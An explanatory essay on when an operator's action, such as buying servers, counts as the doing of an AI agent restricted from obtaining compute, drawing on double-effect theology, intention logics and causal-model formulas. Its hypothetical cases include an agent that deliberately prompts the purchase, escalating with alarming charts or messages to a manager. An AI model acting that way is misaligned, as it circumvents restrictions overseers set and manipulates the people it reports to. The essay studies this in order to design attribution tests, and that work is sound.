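# Intended and merely foreseen human responses: when a person's action is attributed to an AI

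## What does it mean to attribute a human's action to an AI?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems act on the world partly through people. An AI agent, meaning an AI that carries out tasks with some independence, can run a program or send a payment itself. It can also write a message, which may lead a reader to do something the AI had no permission to do. Developers and operators restrict what such agents may do, and they can disagree about whether a restriction covers only what the AI does directly or also what people do because of the AI. To *attribute* a person's action to an AI is to count that action as something the AI brought about, so that a restriction on the AI covers it. A narrow test attributes only the human responses that the AI intended, while a wide test also attributes those it foresaw. Both tests depend on a distinction between intention and foresight that moral theologians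 developed over several centuries for other purposes, many of which concerned killing.

### The server purchase

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to schedule its computing jobs. The agent is not allowed to obtain extra computing capacity, whether by renting servers, buying them or taking over idle machines. It is allowed to write to its operator, the employee who oversees it. The agent accurately reports that a large job will finish two days late. The operator reads the report and buys more servers.

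This could have come about in two ways. In the *planned purchase*, nobody asked for a report. The agent has the goal of finishing the job on time, works out that the operator will buy servers if told of a delay, and writes the report to get the operator to buy them. In the *expected purchase*, the operator asked how the job was going. The agent writes the report because of that request, and correctly predicts that the operator will buy servers. The wording of the report, the operator's decision and the capacity gained are the same in both cases.

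A *response* is whatever a person does, decides or comes to believe because of something the AI did. The operator's new belief that the job will be late is one response, and the purchase is another. Under the narrow test, the agent has obtained capacity, and so broken its restriction, if it planned the purchase but not if it only expected it. Under the wide test, it has broken the restriction in both cases. Both tests have awkward results. With the wide test, an agent may be unable to answer a plain question from its operator truthfully without breaking a rule. With the narrow test, an agent can end up with servers it knew it would get, and the rule against obtaining them doesn't apply.

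Neither test attributes a response to the agent if the agent neither sought nor expected it, such as the operator resigning after reading the report. Both tests depend only on what the agent actually intended or foresaw, so neither attributes the purchase to an agent too limited to predict it. Attributing the purchase to that agent would require a further test, based on what it ought to have foreseen.

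Four terms carry most of the weight. An *end* is what the agent acts for. A *means* is something the agent brings about because it expects that thing to help produce the end, and an agent *intends* its means as well as its ends. A *side effect* is any effect of the act that is neither. *Foresight* is the expectation that an effect will follow, and an effect is *merely foreseen* when the agent expects it but seeks it neither as an end nor as a means. In the planned purchase, the punctual job is the end, and the operator's belief and the operator's spending are means to it. In the expected purchase the end is to answer the operator, and the spending is a side effect. It may even be a welcome side effect, if the agent also has the goal of finishing jobs on time. What matters is whether the agent wrote the report for the sake of the spending. (Turning these everyday definitions into exact ones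 is a good deal harder than stating them.)

### What attribution leaves open

Causation is much broader than attribution. The report causes the purchase in both versions, since the operator would not have bought servers that day without it, and it would still have been a cause if nobody could have predicted the purchase. A rule that covered every effect of a message would forbid nearly all messages. Attributing an action to an AI also does not reduce the responsibility of the person who acted. The thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas holds in *The Summa Theologica* that one man's words can lead another into sin, but that only the sinner's own will is a sufficient cause of the sin. He calls the words an "occasion", or imperfect cause. The operator still bought the servers and could have decided otherwise, even when a test also attributes the purchase to the agent.

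Blame adds a judgement about fault or character to attribution. Someone can attribute the purchase to an AI and still doubt that it makes sense to blame an AI. A manager who wants to know whether a restriction held needs to settle the attribution, but not the blame.

Whether an act is permissible depends on all the relevant considerations. Suppose the company lets its agent obtain capacity in emergencies, and the late job would leave a hospital without its records. The planned purchase still counts as the agent obtaining capacity, but the exception permits it. An agent can also do wrong without violating this restriction. If its report is a lie, the lie is wrong whatever the operator does next. Legal liability is a separate question of who must pay or face punishment, and courts have their own standards for deciding it. For example, the company owes the vendor for the servers under either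 test.

### The doctrine of double effect

The distinction between intended and merely foreseen effects is best known from the doctrine of double effect. Under this doctrine, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* summarises it, a person may sometimes cause a harm as a merely foreseen side effect of doing good, even when it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to that good.

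The usual starting point is Aquinas's discussion of self-defence in the *Summa* (CCEL, *Whether it is lawful to kill a man in self-defense*). Augustine had held that a private person may not kill even to save his own life. Aquinas replied that one act can have two effects, "only one of which is intended, while the other is beside the intention". A man who fights off an attacker intends to save himself, and the attacker's death is beside his intention. Since an act's moral character depends on what the person intends, the defence is lawful if he uses no more force than he needs. Aquinas added that a private person may not intend to kill in self-defence, but a soldier or an officer of the law may do so for the public good.

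David Černý notes that scholars still dispute what "beside the intention" means. Vicente Alonso, in a 1937 dissertation, read Aquinas as forbidding the attacker's death only as an ultimate goal, which leaves the defender free to choose it as a means. The Jesuit theologian Joseph Mangan argued for the stricter reading in *An Historical Analysis of the Principle of Double Effect* (1949). He pointed out that Aquinas, in the same article, describes officials as *intending* a death for the sake of the common good, which makes that death a means. Cardinal Cajetan had read the passage this way early in the sixteenth century. His example was a physician, who intends the patient's health and also the potion or diet that restores it, but not the weakness that follows from the medicine. If "intend" covered only ultimate goals, the narrow test would miss the planned purchase, because the agent sought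 the servers only for the sake of the job.

Mangan's own statement of the principle has become a standard one. A person may perform an act that he foresees will have both a good and a bad effect if four conditions hold together:

1. The act is good in itself, or at least indifferent.
2. The person intends the good effect and not the bad one.
3. The good effect does not come about by means of the bad one.
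4. There is a proportionately serious reason for allowing the bad effect.

Many writers add that the person must try to keep the harm small. Michael Walzer argued in 1977 that those who cause foreseen harm in war must accept some extra risk themselves, or give up some of the benefit, to reduce that harm.

Philosophers usually illustrate the doctrine of double effect with two bombers. The terror bomber kills civilians to weaken the enemy's resolve. The tactical bomber attacks a military target and knows that civilians nearby will die. Suppose both raids are certain to kill the same number of people. According to the doctrine, terror bombing is wrong because it uses the deaths as a means, while tactical bombing can be permissible because the deaths are a side effect.

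The terror bomber's plan depends on how people respond to the deaths, though discussions of this pair concentrate on the deaths themselves. To win the war, he needs the deaths to make the survivors and their government lose heart and surrender. Losing heart and surrendering are both responses in the sense defined above, so the doctrine's usual example of an intended means is already a plan that works through what other people decide, like the planned purchase. The tactical bomber may also expect the raid to damage morale, but destroying a munitions factory stops it from producing shells whether or not anyone loses heart.

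Unlike the bomber, who kills in order to coerce people, the agent gives a true report, and the operator has every right to buy servers. The bomber case shows that one person's decision can be a means in another's plan, but it does not yet give a reason to treat a harmless, freely chosen purchase as the agent's own act.

### From permissibility to attribution

The doctrine of double effect uses the distinction between intended and merely foreseen effects to determine whether a person may do something. The narrow test uses the same distinction to determine whether something counts as the agent's doing at all. This second use needs its own argument, because Mangan's fourth condition requires the tactical bomber to have a serious reason for causing deaths he merely foresees. He would need no such reason if those deaths did not count as something he brought about.

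The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several common misreadings of the doctrine of double effect, including the view that harm is excused if it was foreseen but not intended. Classing civilian casualties as side effects does not show that the attackers were free of moral responsibility for them or acted permissibly. A doctor could not justify giving a lethal dose of morphine for kidney stones by saying that he foresaw the death but did not intend it.

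Aquinas would not have accepted the narrow test as an account of responsibility either. In another article, CCEL's *Whether the consequences of the external action increase its goodness or malice*, he says that foreseen consequences make an act better or worse, because a man who acts despite seeing that many evils may follow shows a more disordered will. He thinks unforeseen consequences also count if they usually follow from the nature of the act, but not if they are rare and accidental. In one of his examples, the consequence is a human response. The good deeds of a preacher's hearers add to the preacher's merit, "especially when such is his intention", so intention strengthens the connection but isn't necessary for it. When he turns from self-defence to accidental killing in CCEL's next article, he excuses a man who goes about lawful business with due care, but not one who is careless.

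Aquinas comes closest to the server purchase in his discussion of *scandal*, the theological term for leading another person into sin by word or deed. He says that one man directly causes another's sin if he intends it, or if he does something "of such a nature as to lead another into sin", such as sinning in public. If neither is true, and an ill-disposed neighbour reacts to a good deed with envy, the neighbour alone is at fault. This standard is broader than the narrow test because it covers people who did not intend the result, and it differs from the wide test because it considers intention and the kind of deed, not foresight. By this standard, an accurate report written at the operator's request probably belongs with the good deed, but an alarming and one-sided report might not, whatever the agent intended. The Catholic Catechism goes further in a paragraph reprinted in Beliefnet's *Respect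 for the souls of others*, which says that those who use their power in a way that leads others to do wrong are responsible for the evil they have "directly or indirectly encouraged".

The tradition did apply double effect to questions of responsibility. Mangan reports that manuals of moral theology usually place the principle under "principles of imputability", the rules for deciding what a person is responsible for. The manuals apply it to scandal and to *material cooperation*, which roughly means giving help that someone else uses for a wrong, and both involve other people's actions. The Jesuit Gury, whose textbook of 1850 gave the principle its modern form, wrote that a person is not always obliged to prevent a sin when his lawful act gives someone else the occasion for it. This gives the narrow test some support. But Gury also required a more serious reason the more probable the bad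 effect was and the closer it was to the act. He counted foreseen effects and varied how much justification they required. The narrow test has no such scale, and it excludes a merely foreseen purchase even when the agent was certain of it.

Cavanaugh (2016), in *Anscombe, Thomson, and Double Effect*, credits Elizabeth Anscombe with introducing double effect into contemporary English-language philosophy. She came nearer to using the distinction for responsibility itself. In her 1958 essay "Modern Moral Philosophy", she attacked the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick for denying any difference between foreseen and intended consequences "as far as responsibility is concerned" (quoted at the opening of *The Ethical Relevance of the Intended/Foreseen Distinction According to Anscombe*). Yet she held in the same essay that people answer for the bad consequences of their bad actions but not for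 those of their good ones. On this view, responsibility depends largely on whether the act itself was good or bad, so an agent that lied in its report could not excuse itself by saying that it had merely foreseen a harmful purchase. First Things' *The Use and Abuse of Double Effect* recounts that she thought the distinction "absolutely essential" but blamed its misuse, which she called "double-think about double-effect", for the lack of concern among Catholics about killing the innocent in war.

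Some philosophers doubt that intention determines even whether an act is permissible. Judith Jarvis Thomson, Anscombe's opponent in Cavanaugh's paper, imagined a doctor, the only one available, who gives a dying patient a lethal injection out of revenge, though the patient desperately wants it. Thomson held that the motive reveals something bad about the doctor but has no bearing on whether she may give the injection. Cavanaugh answers that the doctor has lost her profession's aim of relieving pain and so has created her own moral dilemma. If Thomson is right, the distinction between intention and foresight helps us judge agents rather than acts. The narrow test could still be useful, because a company might well want to know if its agent plans to use the operator to get to servers. Such an agent may try other routes later, and this reason for caring about intention doesn't depend on double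 effect.

Relying on another person's act does not always make one's own act wrong, either. Mangan quotes Aquinas on a man who shows a robber where his treasure is in order to save his life. The man's plan depends on the robber taking the treasure, but Aquinas says the man does not sin, because one may sometimes make use of another's malice without consenting to it. The narrow test, applied literally, attributes the theft to its victim. Anyone who finds that absurd will want either to describe more carefully what the victim relied on or to limit the test to cases where a restriction is in force.

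The second course seems better for AI. Whoever writes a restriction on an agent decides how far it reaches, and can justify the narrow test by the restriction's purpose, without appealing to the doctrine. The fourth condition would then need a replacement. The company could use the narrow test to decide whether its agent has obtained servers, and cover foreseen purchases with a separate duty of care. That duty could, for instance, require the agent to mention in its report any cheaper way of finishing the job.

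## How does a plan show which human responses it relies on?

A company that adopts the narrow test has to tell whether an agent planned a purchase or only expected it. Anscombe and, later, the philosopher Michael Bratman looked for intention in the structure of a plan, meaning which steps the agent takes in order to bring about other steps. The wording of the report doesn't settle the question. Neither do the agent's wants, because an agent can welcome a purchase it did nothing to seek, and people often seek things they dread.

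### Asking why

In *Intention* (1957), Anscombe argued that an action is intentional if it makes sense to ask the person "why?" and expect a reason for acting in reply. Someone who trips, or who doesn't know what they are doing, has no such reason to give. The answers often form a chain, as in an example from the legal philosopher R. A. Duff's *Intention in Action*: he buys a ticket in order to go to Glasgow, and goes to Glasgow in order to visit his aunt.

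In the planned purchase, the agent's plan runs from the report to the operator's belief, then to the spending, and finally to the job finishing on time. Without the spending, the agent would have no reason to write the report. In the expected purchase, the agent writes the report just to answer the operator. It could predict the spending if asked, but that prediction isn't why it writes the report.

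A plan can rely on a human response that the agent dislikes. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) cites a 1960 English case in which a man bribed a mayor to try to expose corruption. The court found that he intended to corrupt a public official. His plan needed the mayor to respond corruptly, however much he disapproved of it. A plan can also rely on something unlikely. Ashton repeats the example of an assassin who fires from so far away that he will probably miss, but who still intends the hit if he makes it. Likewise, an agent that writes to its operator on the slim chance of a purchase has tried to get one.

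Thinking hard about an effect doesn't make it intended. The Information Philosopher's *Double Effect* reproduces Bratman's version of the two bombers, in which the pilot who attacks the munitions plant knows he will also kill the children in the school next door. He has worried a lot about their deaths and weighed them against the military gain. On the commonsense view Bratman sets out, the deaths are still a side effect. So an agent may consider the purchase at length before writing, and even count it as a cost, without planning it.

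*What have I done?* draws on Wittgenstein to argue that intentions are public, so an agent is not the only one who can know its reasons. Its example is a father who sees his small daughter leave her finger in a slamming door and sees her pain directly, without having to infer it. This is easier to accept for people than for software, and whether an AI's recorded reasoning shows its real plan is a separate problem. But one sign that a plan relies on a human response is that the action fails without it. Duff, in *Intention, Foresight and Responsibility*, considers someone who is sure that her action will kill and yet does not intend death, because "her action will not have failed if no one dies". Similarly, if an operator reads an AI agent's report and buys nothing, the agent has failed if it planned the purchase, but if it only expected the purchase, it has still answered a question and merely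 made a wrong prediction.

### If the operator hesitates

An agent that has failed may try again, and Bratman built this into his theory. People are "planning creatures", as Bratman, in *Two Faces of Intention*, puts it, who settle in advance what they will do and let those plans guide and coordinate their later conduct. Bratman (1987), in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*, treats an intention as an element of a partial plan, which still needs filling in. An intended means then has three roles in the agent's later thinking:

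1. It sets further problems, because the agent has to work out how to bring it about.
2. It rules out other plans that conflict with it.
3. It guides conduct, so the agent tracks whether it is succeeding and adjusts if it isn't.

If the agent intends the purchase, it has to find out who approves spending, when the budget is open and which figures will persuade them. An agent that merely expects the purchase needs to know only how late the job is and how to say so clearly.

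The second role shows up in what the agent is willing to propose. Suppose the job would finish on time if the company ran it over two nights on its existing machines. An agent that intends the purchase can't consistently plan to mention this, because the operator would then have no reason to buy. An agent that merely expects the purchase can mention it freely, even though it foresees that the purchase will then fall through. (An agent that cares only about the punctual job might also drop the purchase and switch to this cheaper method, since it intended the servers only as a means.)

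So far the two agents have behaved identically. Now suppose the operator writes back, "I'm not sure we can afford more servers." The agent whose plan relies on the purchase might send a more alarming chart, look for a discount or write to the operator's manager. If all that fails, it might look for capacity elsewhere. The agent that only expected the purchase corrects its forecast and answers any further questions.

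The roles are good evidence of intention, but an agent can intend a response without showing all of them. In *The Loop Case and Kamm's Doctrine of Triple Effect*, Liao (2008) imagines a party guest whose mortal enemy asks him to pass a tray of nuts. The guest notices that the tray contains nuts the enemy is deathly allergic to, and passes it. He had no earlier plan to kill and never searched for a method, and we can add that he wouldn't try again if the enemy didn't eat the nuts. Liao thinks the guest clearly intends to kill, and this seems right.

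The guest was also doing what his enemy asked and what good manners required. Similarly, an operator's request doesn't guarantee that an agent is merely answering it. An agent might reply to a routine question *because* the reply will get it servers, and then stop pursuing them if the operator hesitates. Persistence after a setback is therefore strong evidence of a plan, but giving up is only weak evidence against one. If the agent sends a single message and doesn't follow up, its conduct may not show whether it had a plan.

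### A logic of commitment

Bratman's theory soon reached computer science. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, sketched the architecture of an agent that finds means to its ends and weighs competing options with limited time to think. Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is Choice with Commitment*, formalized the three roles in a logic, which they offered as a specification for artificial agents. A 1994 survey page, *Cohen and Levesque - intention*, lists seven properties that they required of any theory of intention. Three are Bratman's roles, three concern the agent's beliefs about its chances of success, and the last is that agents "need not intend all the expected side effects of their intentions".

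It is surprisingly hard to build a logic in which an agent can foresee a result of its action without having that result as a goal. Cohen and Levesque describe an agent's mind through *possible worlds*, which are complete courses that events could take. An agent believes something if it is true in every world compatible with its beliefs, and has something as a goal if it is true in every world it has chosen. The chosen worlds must all be ones the agent believes possible. If the agent has chosen to answer the operator and believes that the operator will then buy servers, every chosen world contains the purchase. The purchase therefore counts as a goal, which is the *side-effect problem*. *Pro-attitudes*, from the same survey, gives the example of a patient who has the goal of going to the dentist and knows it will hurt, but does not have the goal of being hurt.

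Cohen and Levesque's answer was to define intention through commitment. They call a commitment a *persistent goal*. For an agent x and a state of affairs p:

P-GOAL(x, p) = GOAL(x, LATER p) and BEL(x, not p) and [x does not drop GOAL(x, LATER p) before believing that p is true or that p will never be true]

An agent has a persistent goal that p if it has the goal that p will become true, believes that p isn't true yet, and keeps the goal until it believes that p has been achieved or can't be achieved. An agent intends an action if it has a persistent goal to have done the action just after believing that it was about to do it.

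This definition handles the hesitant operator well. Suppose the agent learns that the operator might not buy after all. Some of its chosen worlds now contain no purchase, so the purchase is no longer a goal. The agent can drop the purchase at once if it was only a side effect, but not if it was a persistent goal, because the purchase has neither happened nor become impossible. A table in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation* (Creel, 2005) gives the general result that a persistent goal that p, together with a belief that p implies q, does not entail a persistent goal that q.

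The solution is incomplete, however. Creel says that it works in many cases "though not perfectly", and Rao and Georgeff reached a similar verdict in *Asymmetry Thesis and Side-Effect Problems in Linear-Time and Branching-Time Intention Logics* (1991). One gap follows from the definition. Everything an agent believes holds in all its chosen worlds, so an agent that confidently expects a purchase also has it as a goal. If the agent keeps expecting the purchase until it sees it happen, all three conditions hold, whatever its reason for writing the report. By the same reasoning, anyone who confidently expects the sun to rise has a persistent goal that it will. Cohen and Levesque's full definitions of intention require more, but commitment was supposed to keep side effects out. It does so only if the agent's confidence wavers at some point, so commitment alone can't tell the two agents apart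 when the operator buys at once.

In 1992, Munindar Singh pointed out a different fault, that a persistent goal doesn't require the agent to do anything. Suppose an agent has the persistent goal that Helmut Kohl, then the German chancellor, stand on top of Mount Everest. Given a few assumptions about the agent's beliefs, the logic implies that Kohl will get there even if no one tries to get him there. Creel, Menzel and Ioerger (2007) repaired the theory partly by attaching an expected outcome to each intended action. For example, a lumberjack who swings an axe ten times has a different intention each time, because each swing is expected to cut deeper than the last.

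With this change, the logic can represent an answer to Anscombe's question. The outcome attached to the report is that the operator has a reply in the expected purchase, and that the operator spends money in the planned one. A reminder sent an hour later has its own outcome, which might differ from that of the first report. The logic does not provide a way to discover which outcome belongs to which action, but it shows what a record of an agent's plan would have to contain.

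### Four ways to depend on a response

Saying that a plan relied on a response is vaguer than saying that the agent intended the response. A plan can depend on what a person does in at least four ways.

The response may be a *means*, as in the planned purchase.

A human response may be a *background condition*, which the agent counts on but does nothing to produce. An agent that writes a report usually assumes that someone will read it. If the operator reads every report at nine each morning, the agent can take this for granted. If the operator has been ignoring its messages and the agent marks this one "urgent", getting the report read has become a means to the agent's goal. A purchase can also be a background condition. Suppose the agent must file a usage report every quarter, and the operator always buys servers afterwards. The agent schedules next month's jobs on the servers it expects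 the operator to buy. Its schedule depends on the purchase, but it filed the report because it had to, not to bring the purchase about.

The response may *remove an objection* to acting. Suppose the operator lets the agent decide whether to run an unusually detailed sales forecast. The forecast would clog the company's machines for a week, which would normally be reason enough not to run it. But the agent expects the operator to notice the queue and buy servers, which would clear it, so it runs the forecast. The agent's goal is the forecast itself, but it wouldn't have run it if it had expected the operator to do nothing.

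Finally, the response may be a *tie-breaker*. The operator asks how the job is going, and the agent can send either a table or a chart. Both are accurate, and they are equally clear and quick to make. The agent would have answered in any case, but it chooses the chart because a chart is more likely to prompt a purchase.

One tempting way to find intended responses is the *deletion test*, which asks whether the agent would still act this way if the response were certain not to happen. The agent in the planned purchase would not. But the agent with the forecast would not run it either, and an agent that knew nobody would read its report might not write one. The deletion test finds dependence without showing which kind it is. (Later attempts to put these cases into numbers have to deal with the same difficulty.)

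### Kamm's party

The philosopher Frances Kamm rejected the deletion test as a test of intention, though not under that name, in *Intricate Ethics* (2007). Her main example, which Liao quotes, is a party. The hosts want to have fun, but they foresee a big mess and wouldn't hold the party if they had to clean it up alone. They also foresee that their friends will feel indebted and will therefore help. So they hold the party *because* their friends will feel indebted and clean up but, according to Kamm, not *in order to* make them do so.

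Kamm calls the resulting principle the *doctrine of triple effect*. Double effect distinguishes effects an agent intends from effects it merely foresees. Kamm adds a third kind, effects because of which the agent acts but which it does not intend. She explains this kind through two sorts of reason. The hosts' primary reason for the party is fun. The mess could defeat that reason, but the friends' help removes the threat. The help keeps the primary reason strong enough to act on, but the hosts do not aim to bring it about. Liao notes that a host can also intend the guests' indebtedness as a means. For example, a candidate for the board of a country club might hold a party so that the guests feel indebted and vote for him.

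Kamm developed the doctrine to deal with Thomson's Loop case. A runaway trolley is heading for five people, and someone can divert it onto a side track where one person is sitting. The side track loops back towards the five, so they will survive only because the trolley hits the one and stops. Thomson thought it permissible to divert the trolley, although the collision looks like a means of saving the five. Kamm replied that the five face two threats. Diverting the trolley removes the first, from the front, but creates a second, from behind, which the collision removes. So whoever diverts the trolley does so because it will hit the one, but not in order to hit him.

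She supported this with Bratman's three roles. The person at the switch doesn't look for ways to hit the one man. If the trolley were going to jump over him, the person needn't be willing to push it so that it struck him. And the person could, without inconsistency, divert the trolley and then try to pull him clear.

Liao objects that nobody has the goal of saving five people specifically from a trolley coming from the front, since a trolley from behind would also kill them. The goal is to save them, and the collision is a means to that.

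The objection matters for the narrow test because almost any means can look like the removal of an objection if someone divides the goal finely enough. The planned purchase could be described as running a job, with its lateness as the objection and the servers as what removes it. Two questions help to prevent this. The first is whether the agent's own action created the problem that the response solves. The party creates the mess and the forecast creates the queue, but in the planned purchase the job was late before the agent wrote anything. The second is whether the goal is worth having as described. Fun and a good forecast are worth having for themselves, but rescue from only one direction isn't. Both questions are needed because the Loop passes the first and fails the second.

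### Which kinds of dependence should count

Human responses that a plan uses as means count as intended by definition, but those it only assumes as background conditions should not. If they did, an agent could hardly plan around predictable people without having their actions attributed to it. Background conditions still need watching because they can become means. For example, if an agent has scheduled jobs on servers that the company has yet to buy, a hesitant operator is a problem for it, and it may start to press for the purchase, which then becomes a means.

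Tie-breakers are closer to means than they look. Bratman points out that people sometimes have to choose between equally attractive options. The agent could have done this by picking the table or the chart at random, but it chose the chart to make a purchase more likely. The purchase therefore explains the choice of chart, even though it doesn't explain why the agent replied. It should be attributed to the agent if the chart made the difference, but not if the operator would have bought servers after seeing the table too. One such nudge is trivial, but an agent that writes thousands of reports and breaks every tie the same way could have a large effect on what its company buys.

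Responses that remove an objection are the hardest to classify. The legal scholar Kimberly Ferzan describes, but challenges, the conventional view that a result is intended if it is why the person acted. On that view, the purchase may count as intended, because it is at least part of why the agent ran the forecast. Liao also doubts that Kamm's distinction makes a moral difference. He imagines hosts who invite a very rich friend to an expensive restaurant for the pleasure of his company, but who expect him to insist on paying and would not go if they had to pay themselves. They don't invite him to get the money, but Liao thinks they still take advantage of him, even if they resolve to drop no hints and to refuse his first offer.

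Kamm's defence of the party is that the guests only clean up their own mess, and so leave the hosts no better off than if the guests had never come. Liao replies that friends should aim to do more than break even. Even if Liao is wrong, the defence fails for the forecast. The agent made the queue and the operator paid to clear it, but the company still owns the servers afterwards, and the agent can use them for other jobs. If the restriction exists to stop the agent's capacity from growing through its own choices, it seems to cover this growth.

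One argument against counting the removal of objections is that the agent has no reason to choose its words for their effect on the operator, and it can stop the forecast if the operator hesitates. The operator decides without pressure. A rule that counted the removal of objections could also penalise care. Suppose a second agent would run the forecast whether or not anyone cleared the queue. Its decision depends on no human response, so the narrow test attributes nothing to it. The first agent went ahead only after checking that someone would deal with the consequences, yet under the broader rule it would have broken its restriction and the reckless second agent would not. The rule would also cover much ordinary cooperation, since people routinely start work because they know that colleagues will handle what follows from it.

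The second argument seems stronger, at least for a test meant to identify intended responses. But the company needn't accept the forecast either. Liao remarks that the hosts would show their friends more respect by asking for help with the cleaning. Similarly, if something makes sense to run only if someone buys servers, the company can require its agent to say so before running it. The rule would need an explicit exception for such requests, because an open request for servers is an attempt to get them, and the narrow test would otherwise treat it like the planned purchase.

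## Can the test be written as a formula?

If we look for intention in an agent's plan, someone still has to judge what the plan was. With a formula, anyone could calculate the answer after writing down what the agent believes and values. Cohen and Levesque's logic of commitment doesn't allow this calculation. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) points out that the logic cannot express how much an agent values an outcome or what would have happened if the agent had acted differently.

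The newer formulas build on the *guarantee test*, which is whether the agent would still act this way if the response were certain to happen anyway. In the deletion test, we instead imagine that the response won't happen. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the guarantee test with Alice, who waters her plants. She wouldn't bother if they were sure to grow anyway, so she waters them to make them grow.

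### A model of the server purchase

The formulas apply to a *causal influence model*, a diagram with equations linking an agent's decision, the events it affects and the agent's utility. *Utility* is a number that represents how good an outcome is by the agent's own standards.

A model of the planned purchase needs three main variables. D is 1 if the agent reports the delay and 0 if it stays silent. P is 1 if the operator buys servers and 0 if not. U is the agent's utility. The modeller draws an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly affects, without letting the arrows form a loop. Here, arrows run from D to P and from P to U. Another runs directly from D to U because writing a report takes some effort.

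The next step is to write the equations. All chance goes into separate background variables, so the equations themselves contain no randomness. Let E be 1 on days when the operator is willing to spend, which is 80% of days, and 0 on the rest. Suppose the job is worth 10 to the agent with the new servers and 4 without them, and a report costs 1. (These figures, like those in the later server cases, are an invented illustration and come from none of the papers.) Then:

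P = D × E

U = 4 + 6P − D

A *setting* is a full list of values for the background variables. This model has two settings, a willing day and an unwilling day. The setting and the decision together determine the values of all the other variables.

The decision gets its equation when the agent chooses a *policy*, a rule for what to do given what it can observe. The agent picks the policy with the highest *expected utility*, the average utility across settings, weighted by their probabilities. Reporting gives 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 4 − 1 = 7.8, and silence gives 4, so the agent reports.

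The modeller can also make an *intervention*, which overrides one variable's equation and leaves the others alone. Setting P to 1 shows how the job would go if the servers arrived whatever the agent did. Setting P differs from learning that the operator bought servers, which would be good evidence that the agent had reported. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) sets out Judea Pearl's three levels of causal question. The lowest is prediction from observed patterns, the next is the effects of interventions, and the highest is counterfactuals, which concern what would have happened instead. The formulas for intention need counterfactuals because they compare reporting with silence on the same day, with the operator in the same mood.

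This model represents the operator only as an equation with some randomness, as it might represent the weather. That seems reasonable if the agent has a fixed estimate of how the operator responds, but it would be a poor model of an operator who learns to discount an alarmist agent's reports. For such cases, Hammond and colleagues extend the models to several agents, each with its own decisions and utilities.

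### Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition

The simple guarantee test gives the wrong answer when an agent has two reasons to act and either would be enough. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner imagine Louis, who wants to kill both his cousin Rufus and Sibella, and plants a bomb at the table where they are having lunch. If either were going to die anyway, he would still plant the bomb to kill the other, so by the simple test he intends neither death.

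Their solution is to guarantee several outcomes at once. Let *a* be the agent's action and EU its expected utility. The agent *intends to affect* a set of variables O by doing *a* if some set Y, which includes O, meets two conditions:

1. EU(*a*) ≤ EU(*b*, with Y fixed at the values *a* would have given it), for at least one alternative action *b*.
2. No smaller set taken from Y meets condition 1.

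Condition 1 holds when some alternative becomes at least as good as what the agent did, once the variables in Y are fixed at the values the action would give them. For Louis, this requires fixing both deaths, so he intends to affect both. Condition 2 excludes side effects. If Louis wanted only Rufus dead, fixing both deaths would still remove his reason for the bomb, but fixing Rufus's death alone would be enough, so Sibella's death would not count as intended.

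In the planned purchase, the alternative to reporting is silence. If P is fixed at the value a report would have given it, the operator buys on willing days even though the agent wrote nothing. Silence is then worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 4 = 8.8, compared with 7.8 for reporting. The agent would rather have the servers without the effort of writing, so it intends to affect the purchase.

The choice of alternatives can change the result. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe Daniel, a philanthropist who can support five schools and four clinics, support two schools and five clinics, or do nothing. Each school or clinic is worth 1 to him, and either programme costs 1 to run. He chooses the first programme, which is worth 8 after costs. If this is compared only with doing nothing, he counts as intending to support both the schools and the clinics. But if it is also compared with the second programme,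 he counts as intending to affect only the schools, because he would switch if all five schools were guaranteed support anyway, making the second programme worth 9. That seems wrong. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore compare an action only with a chosen *reference set*, usually a default such as doing nothing, and sometimes also what society would regard as the moral choice.

For an AI agent, someone has to make this choice, and silence isn't always the right default. If the operator has asked a question, a plain answer is the natural comparison. Suppose a chart leads to a purchase on 80% of days, and an equally clear table on 70%. An agent with the utilities above gets 7.8 from the chart and 7.2 from the table. If the purchase were guaranteed on the days when the chart would have produced it, the table would be worth 7.8 too. The agent therefore chose the chart over the table for the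 sake of the purchase. The result is the same if the agent also values answering the question, because both formats do that equally well. The formula can therefore detect when the purchase breaks a tie between equally good answers, but only if the auditor includes the table in the reference set.

The definition also covers the Loop case, on which Kamm and Liao disagreed. If the model has separate variables for the trolley hitting the man, the man dying and the trolley stopping, whoever pulls the lever intends the collision but not the death. This agrees with Liao, at least about the collision.

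Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner measure blame separately. Their *degree of blameworthiness* starts from how much more likely an outcome is after the action than after an alternative, and falls if the alternative would have been more burdensome for the agent. In the purchase example, the degree is 0.8 whether the agent planned the purchase or only expected it, because silence never leads to a purchase and places no burden on the agent. The measure is a sort of graded version of the wide test. It can also use the probabilities the agent ought to have had, as with a doctor who prescribes a drug without reading the warnings.

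### Two faults and a repair

An agent can intend to affect a variable without intending the particular value it takes. A doctor who removes part of a cancer patient's lung intends to affect whether the patient lives, but if the patient dies, the doctor did not intend the death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore add a second definition. An agent *intends to bring about* an outcome if it intends to affect the variable, thinks the outcome possible given its action, and would do no better with any other possible outcome.

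Ward and colleagues find two faults in the earlier definition. It can count an agent as intending an outcome the agent cannot influence, and it can fail to count the outcome the agent acted for as intended. Their example is a recommendation algorithm that gains utility when a user keeps watching, so it shows addictive content. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app on, which is the best possible result for the algorithm but has nothing to do with what it showed. Under the earlier definition, the algorithm intends the user to watch only in this case, and not when the addictive content keeps the user watching.

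The same thing can happen with servers. Suppose on rare days head office has already ordered a huge new cluster, on which the job would be worth 12. The cluster arrives whether or not the agent writes its report. Because the cluster is the best capacity the agent could end up with, the earlier definition implies that the agent writes the report to bring about the cluster, not the operator's purchase.

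Ward and colleagues repair this by attaching intention to an outcome in a particular setting. An agent intentionally causes the outcomes of O in setting *e* by following a policy if:

1. There is a set of variables Y that includes O, and for each variable in Y a list of settings in which to guarantee its outcome. For the variables in O, the list includes *e*.
2. With these guarantees in place, some alternative policy has at least as much expected utility as the agent's policy has without them.
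3. No smaller choice of variables or settings meets condition 2.

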